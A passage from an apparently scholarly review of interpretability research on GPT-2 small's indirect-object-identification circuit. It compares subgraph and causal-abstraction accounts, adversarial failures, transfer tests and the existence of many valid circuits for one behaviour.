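Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had found a similar direction in the same place. They swapped it between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary, John, John" and "John, Mary, John". The model changed its answer in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% when they swapped the entire activation vector. Many swaps may fail because both sentences repeat "John", so in Wang and colleagues' formula the token signal still counts against John after the position signal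 has changed.

The subgraph and the variable agree less closely at the level of individual heads. Wu and colleagues searched for the position variable in each layer-8 head separately and got an IIA of 0% every time. When they searched all the layer's heads together, leaving out one at a time, the heads that mattered most were 8.6 and 8.10, the two layer-8 heads in the published circuit. But an alignment using only those two had an IIA below 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the layer's heads.

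A head that scores 0% may still carry some of the position signal. If three heads each supply a third of the push towards "John", none of them changes the answer alone, so Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in logit difference. Wu and colleagues object that the logit difference can fall by half without any change in the model's behaviour, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Both points are fair, so it seems best to report both numbers for a variable that several heads share.

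The dispute matters most for the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues found contributes little. Swapping all of its hidden activations never changed the answer. But when Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction within those activations, swapping that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Much of the direction lay in activity that the block's output weights ignore. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, caused by the dormant pathway described earlier. Wu and colleagues reply that the swap changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, so they regard the search as having failed to find anything. On either view, these results are not good evidence that the MLP block carries the position variable in ordinary runs.

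*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also partially tests O. It swaps the outputs of whole heads at the final position, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, swapping a set of three heads was enough to make the model prefer the source's answer in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs. No single head or pair of heads among all 144 was enough.

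Three heads can be enough here because they only have to change the answer while the rest of the network runs normally. The subgraph needs 26 because it has to produce the answer with the other heads ablated. The result also doesn't show which variable the three heads carry. Changing the repeated name in these sentences changes both its position and the answer, so heads that carry either the position signal or the answer would pass the test.

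Wu and colleagues looked for the answer in layer 9. Head 9.9 mattered most there but scored 0% by itself, and they needed up to 11 heads to reach the layer's best score.

### A model with two signals

Mueller and colleagues built a causal model directly from the position and token signals for MIB. They repeated Wang and colleagues' swaps on their own sentences and fitted a new formula:

logit difference = 0.069 + 2.018 · position + 0.687 · token,

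where each signal is now either 1 or −1. The model has a variable for the repeated name's place and another for its identity. Its output variable compares both with the original sentence, sets a signal to −1 if there is a mismatch, and applies the formula.

An ordinary run never has a mismatch, so the model predicts 2.77 for every sentence. It predicts 1.40 if an intervention changes only the token, −1.26 if it changes only the position, and −2.64 if it changes both.

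Unlike the three-step procedure, this model doesn't list names or remove any, and it outputs a number instead of a name. Its two signals can also indicate different names to avoid, whereas the procedure has only one variable for the repeated name. A perfect result would support the claim that GPT-2 small keeps two separable signals, but it wouldn't show how the network detects the repetition or retrieves the other name.

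Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and token variables in the four S-inhibition heads. They tried each variable in every combination of whole heads, and reported position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and token in head 8.10. They also used DAS to find directions within the heads' outputs. DAS had mean squared errors of 1.93 for position and 2.19 for token, compared with 2.26 and 2.67 for swapping whole heads. They take this as evidence that the two signals can be separated, and that directions separate them better than whole heads do.

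The evidence is much better for position than for the token. The square root of 1.93 is about 1.4, so a typical prediction was off by about 1.4, while changing the position should move the logit difference by 4.0. For the token, the typical error was 1.5 and the expected change is only 1.4. Even a perfect alignment would have some error, because the formula gives every sentence the same value and real sentences vary. The published results don't include the error for a patch that changes nothing, so it is hard to tell how much of the token signal the alignment captured.

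The assignment of whole heads is also not clear-cut. For the token, head 7.9 alone had a slightly lower error (2.62) than 8.10 (2.67). Constructive abstraction requires each head to belong to only one variable. Under that constraint, the reported assignment has a total error of 4.92, and giving 7.9 to the token and the other three heads to position is almost as good, with a total of 5.00.

Head 8.10 almost certainly carries some of the position signal too. Using 8.6 alone for position gave an error of 5.28, and adding 8.10 reduced it to 2.77. Wu and colleagues also found that 8.10 is one of the two most important layer-8 heads for position. 8.10 is therefore "the token head" only under the best assignment of whole heads to variables, and a finer alignment could assign different directions in 8.10 to each variable.

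### Heads that the procedure leaves out

Ten of the 26 heads, the two negative and eight backup name movers, have no step of their own in the procedure.

The negative heads attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of whatever they attend to. Removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full network's 3.56. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid overconfidence, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which examines apparent self-repair in networks, follows McDougall and colleagues in calling one of them, 10.7, a copy-suppression head. Under either description, the head has a function in the network. But the procedure outputs only the name "Mary", not a level of confidence, so a step that makes the answer less certain has no function in it.

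Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began contributing more to it. The negative heads also reduced the difference less, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it. They suggest that the model may have learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, but they didn't test this.

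The eight "backup" heads behave in different ways. Four closely resemble name movers even before those are removed. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the first "John", while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues kept the heads whose effect exceeded 2% and acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary.

A causal abstraction can treat these heads as leftover components that stand for nothing in the procedure, or group them with the name movers as part of O. If they are left over, they would keep running when a researcher swaps the name movers' outputs, and might go on promoting the original answer. Grouped with the name movers, they might form a set that carries the answer reliably, but the procedure still wouldn't explain why some heads in the set oppose the rest, or why others become active only after damage.

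If we delete step 3 from the procedure, it gives no answer, but GPT-2 small still completes the sentence with "Mary" when we remove its name movers. The subgraph includes the heads that make this possible. A causal model could also include them, with a variable for whether the name movers are working, but it would no longer be the three-step procedure.

### Claims by reading

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Reading | State of the evidence |
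|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads are enough for IOI when the other heads are ablated | subgraph | 87% of the logit difference, with the MLP blocks left running |
| The 26 heads are all that the model uses | subgraph | fails the hardest test, with gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Each of the 26 heads matters | subgraph | passes, but some effects are only about 1% |
| Negative heads oppose the answer and backup heads can replace name movers | subgraph | supported by ablations, with no counterpart in the procedure |
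| The model avoids the place where the repeated name first appeared | causal abstraction | right direction in all six average results, and about 70–75% of individual swaps |
| Position and token are separate signals | causal abstraction | good evidence for position, weak for token |
| The model lists the names, removes duplicates and outputs the rest | causal abstraction | untested as a whole, and swaps count against removal by name |

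## How the IOI circuit behaves on altered prompts

On ordinary IOI sentences, the 26 heads and the three-step procedure both output "Mary", so a correct answer doesn't favour either account. Their answers can differ on altered sentences. The procedure uses only the names, so it should ignore everything else in the sentence, and it should fail if removing the repeated names leaves nothing to output. The subgraph's answer depends instead on what its heads do with the new sentence and on the values the ablated connections supply.

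### Repeating both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) insert "Mary was happy" into an ordinary IOI sentence, after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives someone a drink. The right answer is still Mary, but both names now occur twice, so the procedure of removing repeated names leaves none. Avoiding the position where a repeated name first appeared doesn't help either, because that rules out both names' first positions. A longer variant also includes "Mary sat on a bench". Nainani and colleagues take the procedure to suppress whichever name occurs most often, which would make it answer "John" here. Taken literally, the procedure again gives no answer, because both names are still repeated.

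The table shows the average logit difference, Mary minus John, over 200 prompts of each kind. The extended circuit is a later version built for the new sentences.

| Mentions of Mary | GPT-2 small | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 2.12 gives Mary odds of about eight to one over John. GPT-2 small therefore usually prefers the right name in sentences where the procedure gives no answer, which counts against the procedure as a general account of the task. However, each extra mention of Mary lowers the model's confidence. A rule such as "avoid the last name mentioned" would get all three kinds of sentence right, but it wouldn't explain this decline. Weighing the evidence against each name might explain both the correct answers and the decline.

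The published circuit fails in a different way, by outperforming the network. When the prompt mentions Mary three times, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the network's. Wang and colleagues had seen GPT-2 small do worse on similar sentences, but they had not run the circuit on those sentences.

Nainani and colleagues attribute the excess to how researchers run the circuit. The published circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and its duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John". Mean ablation removes their input from the other tokens, including the second "Mary". These heads can therefore signal only that "John" is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". In effect, the researcher determines which name the circuit avoids by choosing which token counts as the second "John".

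Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in head 8.6. In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

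The problem couldn't have appeared on the original sentences, which have no second "Mary" to ablate. It is evidence against the published edge set, but not necessarily against the choice of heads. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads and no important new ones. They then restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads, which added 10 edges to the original 110. A third "Mary" required another 10. The extended circuits keep about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, so they are incomplete, but this is a more ordinary flaw than outperforming the full network.

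Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair for the heads, but only after someone has changed the connections.

Nainani and colleagues also looked for the point where the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when Mary comes first in the sentence. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, is a plausible candidate because it responds mostly to whichever name came first. The evidence for its role comes largely from attention patterns, and the researchers leave a fuller study to later work.

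### Bad failures on ordinary sentences

The circuit can also fail on sentences that fit the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for its worst cases instead of its average performance. They ran the circuit on a million pairs of IOI sentences. In each pair, the circuit completed one sentence, and a corrupted sentence supplied the values for the ablated components. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

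When the two sentences had the same place and object, as in the original tests, the median divergence was 0.42 and the mean was 0.59. But 1% of pairs had a divergence above about 2.5, and the largest was 8.83. If the model were certain of one word, the circuit would give that word a probability of about 66% at a divergence of 0.42, and about 1 in 7,000 at 8.83.

In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favors "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's top prediction is the repeated name, which is the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent.

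The task itself doesn't make such failures inevitable for every circuit. The greater-than circuit's worst matched pair had a divergence of only 0.60.

Seven of the ten bad IOI cases involve a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the same tendency when they grouped the full sample by object. They suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but they didn't identify those parts. The ablation may also contribute to the bad cases. In four of the ten, the corrupted sentence shares a name with the original, so the ablated connections carry information about one of the candidate names.

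These failures count against the claim that the edge set is enough, at least if "enough" means on every ordinary sentence. They don't contradict the average that Wang and colleagues reported, since a few terrible cases hardly affect it. They also don't count against the procedure, which correctly predicts that GPT-2 small will answer "Stephen". The procedure predicts the network better than the subgraph does on these sentences, but the heads account for its behavior better than the procedure does on sentences with two repeated names.

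The circuit did far worse when the corrupted sentence could have a different place and object. The mean divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. In the worst case, the model completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test on the grounds that the procedure doesn't depend on the place or object. Their argument uses one meaning of "circuit", the procedure, to set a standard for the other, the subgraph. It may well be true that the procedure doesn't depend on the basketball, but the published subgraph relies on the ablated connections for grammar and context. Changing what those connections carry could therefore break the subgraph even if the full network follows the procedure.

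The choice of object can also affect the full network's performance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts that used eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when they generated the prompts with other random seeds.

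They first suspected a feature in layer 8 that responds to cryptographic keys. But removing its contribution lowered accuracy on these prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%.

This result is evidence against the procedure as a prediction of the next word, because nothing in the procedure depends on the keys. It may not be evidence against the narrower claim about which name the model ranks higher. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, and "the" often follows "give the keys to". A model that continued with "the" could still rank Mary well above John.

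### A circuit for each prompt

All these tests check where one circuit fails. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept the traces for prompts the model answered correctly.

Their method, ACC++, needs neither ablation nor a corrupted prompt. It works backwards from the heads that directly affect the answer:

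1. Take a head that attends from one token to another, and split its input into contributions from earlier components.
2. Divide each contribution among the directions that the head uses to decide where to attend. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible "signal".
3. Remove the most influential signals in turn until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, then repeat the process for the attention heads that sent them.

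The resulting subgraph has to explain why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't have to reproduce the network's answer when everything else is ablated. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so the subgraph is missing parts of the computation.

Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for sentences where the right name comes first and one for sentences where the repeated name comes first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead, and in Gemma-2 2B there was no sharp division. The families were harder to see when they compared only the heads and MLP blocks in each circuit, because many of the same components appear across the circuits.

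Name-mover head 9.9 belongs to both GPT-2 families but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' software describes as indicating the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, so the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive but not conclusive.

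These results challenge the assumption that IOI has one circuit, if a circuit includes the signals its heads exchange. They are weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has two algorithms, because a single algorithm could also send the name movers different signals. It could use one variable for where the repeated name first appeared, with a different value for each name order. The signals that control where head 9.9 attends from the final "to" do point in roughly opposite directions in the two families, as we might expect from such a variable. But a change of sign can't fully explain the grouping, which also depends on which connections and directions the model uses.

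*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits from one family of prompts work on the other. The test matters because circuits that look different can be interchangeable, as the same paper found on a copying task in Pythia models.

### Trying a circuit on other variants

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes such transfer tests, but for circuits found with EAP-IG instead of ACC++. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including seven of IOI. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the resulting circuit on 200 new prompts from every comparable variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit from another variant scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

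Of 136 pairs of variants compared across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the 21 IOI pairs, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. GPT-2 small had no IOI pair in which both circuits transferred. In the one IOI pair where neither did, one variant used ordinary names and the other used labels, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". On the label prompts, the names circuit scored 0.56 and the labels circuit scored 0.83. On the name prompts, the labels circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit scored 0.73.

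Failures in both directions are the paper's strongest evidence for different mechanisms. But its full results for GPT-2 small also support a less dramatic explanation. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits on each variant:

| Test sentences | Their own circuit | Circuit from both name orders | Circuit from sentences with the repeated name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
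| Repeated name first | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Both orders | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Extra mention of the right name | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Passive, "John was given" | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The circuit in the last column scores at most 0.06 below each variant's own circuit, and clearly above it on four variants. One set of edges therefore works about as well across all seven variants as seven sets found separately. Some of the transfers probably failed because the search picked poor edges, not because the model used a different method on the new variant.

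This also complicates the two families that Franco and colleagues found. A circuit from sentences with the repeated name first works on the other order, but a circuit from the other order scores only 0.52 on sentences with the repeated name first, compared with 0.85. Exact edge patching gives the same asymmetry. The connections needed when the repeated name comes first may largely include those needed for the other order.

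The prompts in the row with the extra mention resemble Nainani and colleagues' sentences, but no circuit in that row outperforms the network. These circuits don't specify token positions, and the corrupted sentence keeps both mentions of the right name, so the ablation doesn't hide the second mention.

The transfer results count against the edge set more than the procedure, since they show that the edges a search returns depend heavily on its prompts. This also makes it risky to call any one result "the IOI circuit". A high score doesn't remove the risk, because a circuit can score well while combining two different sets of connections. When the researchers searched on an equal mix of IOI sentences and repeated sequences of names, the GPT-2 circuit they found scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit for IOI alone scored only 0.24 on the sequences, and the circuit for sequences alone scored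 −0.47 on IOI. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% appeared only in the IOI circuit and 32% only in the sequence circuit.

The researchers propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits didn't consistently differ more clearly than circuits from random groups.

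### Limiting the claims to the original sentences

Wang and colleagues could reply that they made both claims only about the kind of sentence they studied. Nainani and colleagues accept that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to generalise, because researchers usually find and test it on one prompt format.

This is a good defence of the subgraph claim against most of these results, because a sentence with a second "Mary" is outside the set of prompts the claim covered. The defence doesn't apply to the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, which is an ordinary IOI prompt. There, the defender has to argue instead that the claim was about an average.

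The same restriction costs the procedure more. In the original sentences, exactly one name repeats, and it always belongs to the giver. Several rules therefore give identical answers:

- remove the repeated name
- avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared
- avoid the person who is giving
- avoid the last name mentioned

If the procedure applies only to these sentences, its correct answers don't support it over the other rules. Researchers would have to intervene inside the network to tell the rules apart, and such experiments already count against removal by name.

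The restriction also makes the explanation less useful, because an account that covers only familiar sentences doesn't help anyone predict how GPT-2 small will complete an unfamiliar one. They could run the model instead, but then they wouldn't need the explanation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are especially concerned about safety, where rare inputs can matter most because an attacker may look for them.

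It is better to state the limits as a condition that new sentences can meet. For example, the claim "if exactly one of two names repeats, GPT-2 small prefers the other" excludes sentences with a second "Mary" but still makes predictions about new wordings and objects. The prompts about keys would test this claim fairly if researchers compared the two names' scores.

The extended circuits suggest a similar claim about the subgraph, because each extra "Mary" needed 10 more edges, and these led to the same five heads. If that pattern holds, a sentence with four mentions should need 140 edges. A researcher could build that circuit without another search and check whether it matches the network.

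## How many circuits one behaviour has

The searches described above returned different edges for different IOI prompts. Whether GPT-2 small has several IOI circuits depends on which meaning of "circuit" we use. If a circuit is a subgraph, two different sets of edges are two circuits, even if their effects are similar. Under the causal abstraction meaning, they count as one circuit if the same high-level model describes both.

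Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. The network has three separate routes to the answer and outputs the largest of their results:

- Route P computes "a or b" and "a and b", then subtracts "a and b" from "a or b".
- Route Q does the same with different neurons.
- Route D computes a − b and drops the minus sign if there is one.

Each route gives the right answer when we set the other two to zero, so the network has at least three subgraph circuits. But P and Q use the same algorithm. Several tests could tell us whether two circuits are the same, and they disagree:

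| Test | P and Q | P and D |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have the same edges? | no | no |
| Does each work on every input the other works on? | yes | yes |
| Does one high-level model with variables for "a or b" and "a and b" describe both? | yes | no |
| Does one high-level model with no intermediate variables describe both? | yes | yes |

The last row shows that the number of algorithms depends on the level of detail we choose. If the high-level model only has to output XOR, all three routes count as the same algorithm.

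The number of subgraphs a researcher counts also depends on the choice of node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits built from whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks, even for unrelated tasks, so a researcher could count one circuit for many tasks. Circuits built from single MLP neurons are specific to their task, but most of the neurons change from one example to the next, so a researcher using these nodes could count many circuits for a single task.

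### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate subgraph. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every subgraph as a network of its own, with everything else deleted, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of the 85 by labelling its neurons with logic gates such as "and" or "or". A set of labels was valid if it met the consistency condition described earlier. The 85 subgraphs averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

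They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and trying to align their intermediate steps with every group of neurons. They found 159 minimal alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Neither meaning of "circuit" identifies a unique circuit for a behaviour. We also can't infer the algorithm from the subgraph alone, or the subgraph from the algorithm alone.

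Some of these alternatives hardly differ, though. The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of one subgraph in another XOR network. The first two disagree only about the gate for the output neuron. If r and s are the neurons that feed into it, one interpretation says the output is "not r", and the other says "s and not r":

| Inputs | r | s | "not r" | "s and not r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
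| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two gates differ only when r and s are both 0. No input produces that combination, but an interchange intervention could. If we run the network on (0, 1) and set s to the value it has on (1, 1), the output should be 1 under "not r" and 0 under "s and not r". The search evidently counted both gates because it checked only combinations that occur in ordinary runs.

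The other counts probably include near-duplicates. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect subgraph gives another perfect subgraph. In the appendix's network, four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect alignments. Two of those four combine "a and b" with "a or b" and differ only in where the negations go. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network computes "a or b" in one layer and copies it to the next, an alignment with either layer is correct.

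So the totals exaggerate how many seriously different explanations there are. Still, Méloux and colleagues could not get a single answer by preferring the sparsest explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 when they started from subgraphs, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted subgraph. The larger totals are underestimates, because the search skipped subgraphs that included more than about 70% of the network.

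Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained some networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting this to leave less spare capacity for each gate. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but they are also vastly larger.

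A full count is impossible for bigger networks, so Méloux and colleagues looked for a counterexample to the claim that a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid subgraphs in its last few layers alone. Any valid subgraph of the earlier layers can be joined to any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

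### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if the goal is only to predict or control a network. They interpret the dispute about dormant pathways this way, because Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations are useful for prediction and control. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

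The comparison with physics works only for explanations that agree on everything we might test. "Not r" and "s and not r" make the same predictions until somebody edits the network. So the pragmatic reply is reasonable for people who want to predict ordinary runs, but weaker for people who plan to intervene or worry about unusual inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who do want a unique explanation. Full causal abstraction, unlike IIA, would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will be enough, since it seems odd to dismiss a completely different one just for having one more node. They accept that language models may not have the same problem as their tiny networks, but argue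 that somebody would then need to show why.

### Different edges, same performance

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies this question in real language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model should output the sixth. The rule is the same whichever words are used, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task. They used four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC with each set on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

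At first the circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words also worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare words (92.1% against 71.7% in the largest model).

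Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges unique to one condition help that condition more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one, and measured accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

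The circuits also had a common core. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, because the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14% in the largest model.

Much of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a single band in the largest model. Yet circuits from the same band worked almost equally well on one another's test prompts. A single run of ACDC would not have shown which edges would recur, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

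To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. Adding the edges unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as different as these.

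This is good evidence that different edges don't imply different mechanisms. It is less clear evidence for the title's claim that the circuits share only one mechanism, because routes P and D in the XOR network would also work on each other's inputs, even though they use different algorithms.

The interchange tests don't settle this. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced a model's entire residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in a different frequency band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which was at or near the end of the network in several models. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer. A successful swap therefore shows that the model represents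 its answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that the model finds the answer in the same way.

The core, meaning the heads common to all five conditions, provides better evidence for a common algorithm. Earlier research had explained this kind of copying through previous-token heads and induction heads, and both types were concentrated in the core. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the core contained every head labelled as an induction head.

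Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and varied only word frequency. They also acknowledge that ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so they could have missed cases where bands use the same edge at different positions. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well and had a common core, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. They did not repeat the interchange tests on that task.

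### Source-level and edge-level scoring

How many circuits a researcher finds also depends on how strictly the score treats edges. Suppose a node u feeds into v and w, with

v = u
w = 2u
y = v + w

and u is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The full network outputs 3. Now take a circuit that includes the edge from u to v but not the edge from u to w. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges, so w reads the corrupted value and y is 1. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. Node u qualifies because of its edge to v, so w reads the clean value too, and y is 3. The circuit now looks perfect, although it lacks an edge that the network needs.

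Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions at both the edge level and the source level. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with source-level scoring in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. Source-level scoring also gives two circuits with different edges the same score if those edges leave from the same nodes. The researchers therefore recommend edge-level scoring for any comparison between circuits.

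Source-level scoring won't necessarily give the higher score, because the extra edges it keeps may carry signals that oppose the right answer. As described earlier, Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they ablated edges than when they ablated nodes.

### IOI subgraphs with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that could do IOI with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two resulting subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges had appeared in every subgraph.

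Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, the network's preference for one name is roughly a sum of contributions from individual edges. There are so many subsets of edges that some with little overlap have nearly the same total. If the right name leads by a large enough margin, small differences in the total don't change the answer.

They argue that A and B are both active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But their removal test makes it hard to see B as independent of A. When they removed A, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when most of the remaining network is inactive.

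The claim that the 20 subgraphs have no meaningful core also seems too strong. The 11 edges they share reached more than 90% accuracy alone, and just three edges reached 86.7%. Those three form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7, a negative head in the published IOI circuit, lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The three-edge subgraph leaves out the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head should attend about equally to every word. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once. If this is right (Chen and colleagues don't test it), the subgraph answers correctly by counting mentions. Wang and colleagues' swaps suggest that the intact model relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared. An accurate subgraph could therefore run an algorithm that the full network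 doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues reply that even these three edges aren't essential, because they found accurate subgraphs without them when they searched each name order separately. This is weak evidence, because if the right name always comes first, a subgraph can succeed by outputting the first name without detecting the repeated one. On sentences with both orders, subgraphs without the three edges averaged only 52.3%.

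The number of circuits also falls if each one must meet a stricter requirement. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times and required only the right choice of name, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When the circuits had to match the model's predictions for every word, the two least similar shared 34%.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that circuits with different edges may be the same mechanism. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, such as the discovery method, the ablation and the metric, and 7,561 of these returned a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits had 4% of their edges in common, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most common result located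 the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common located it mainly in the late layers.

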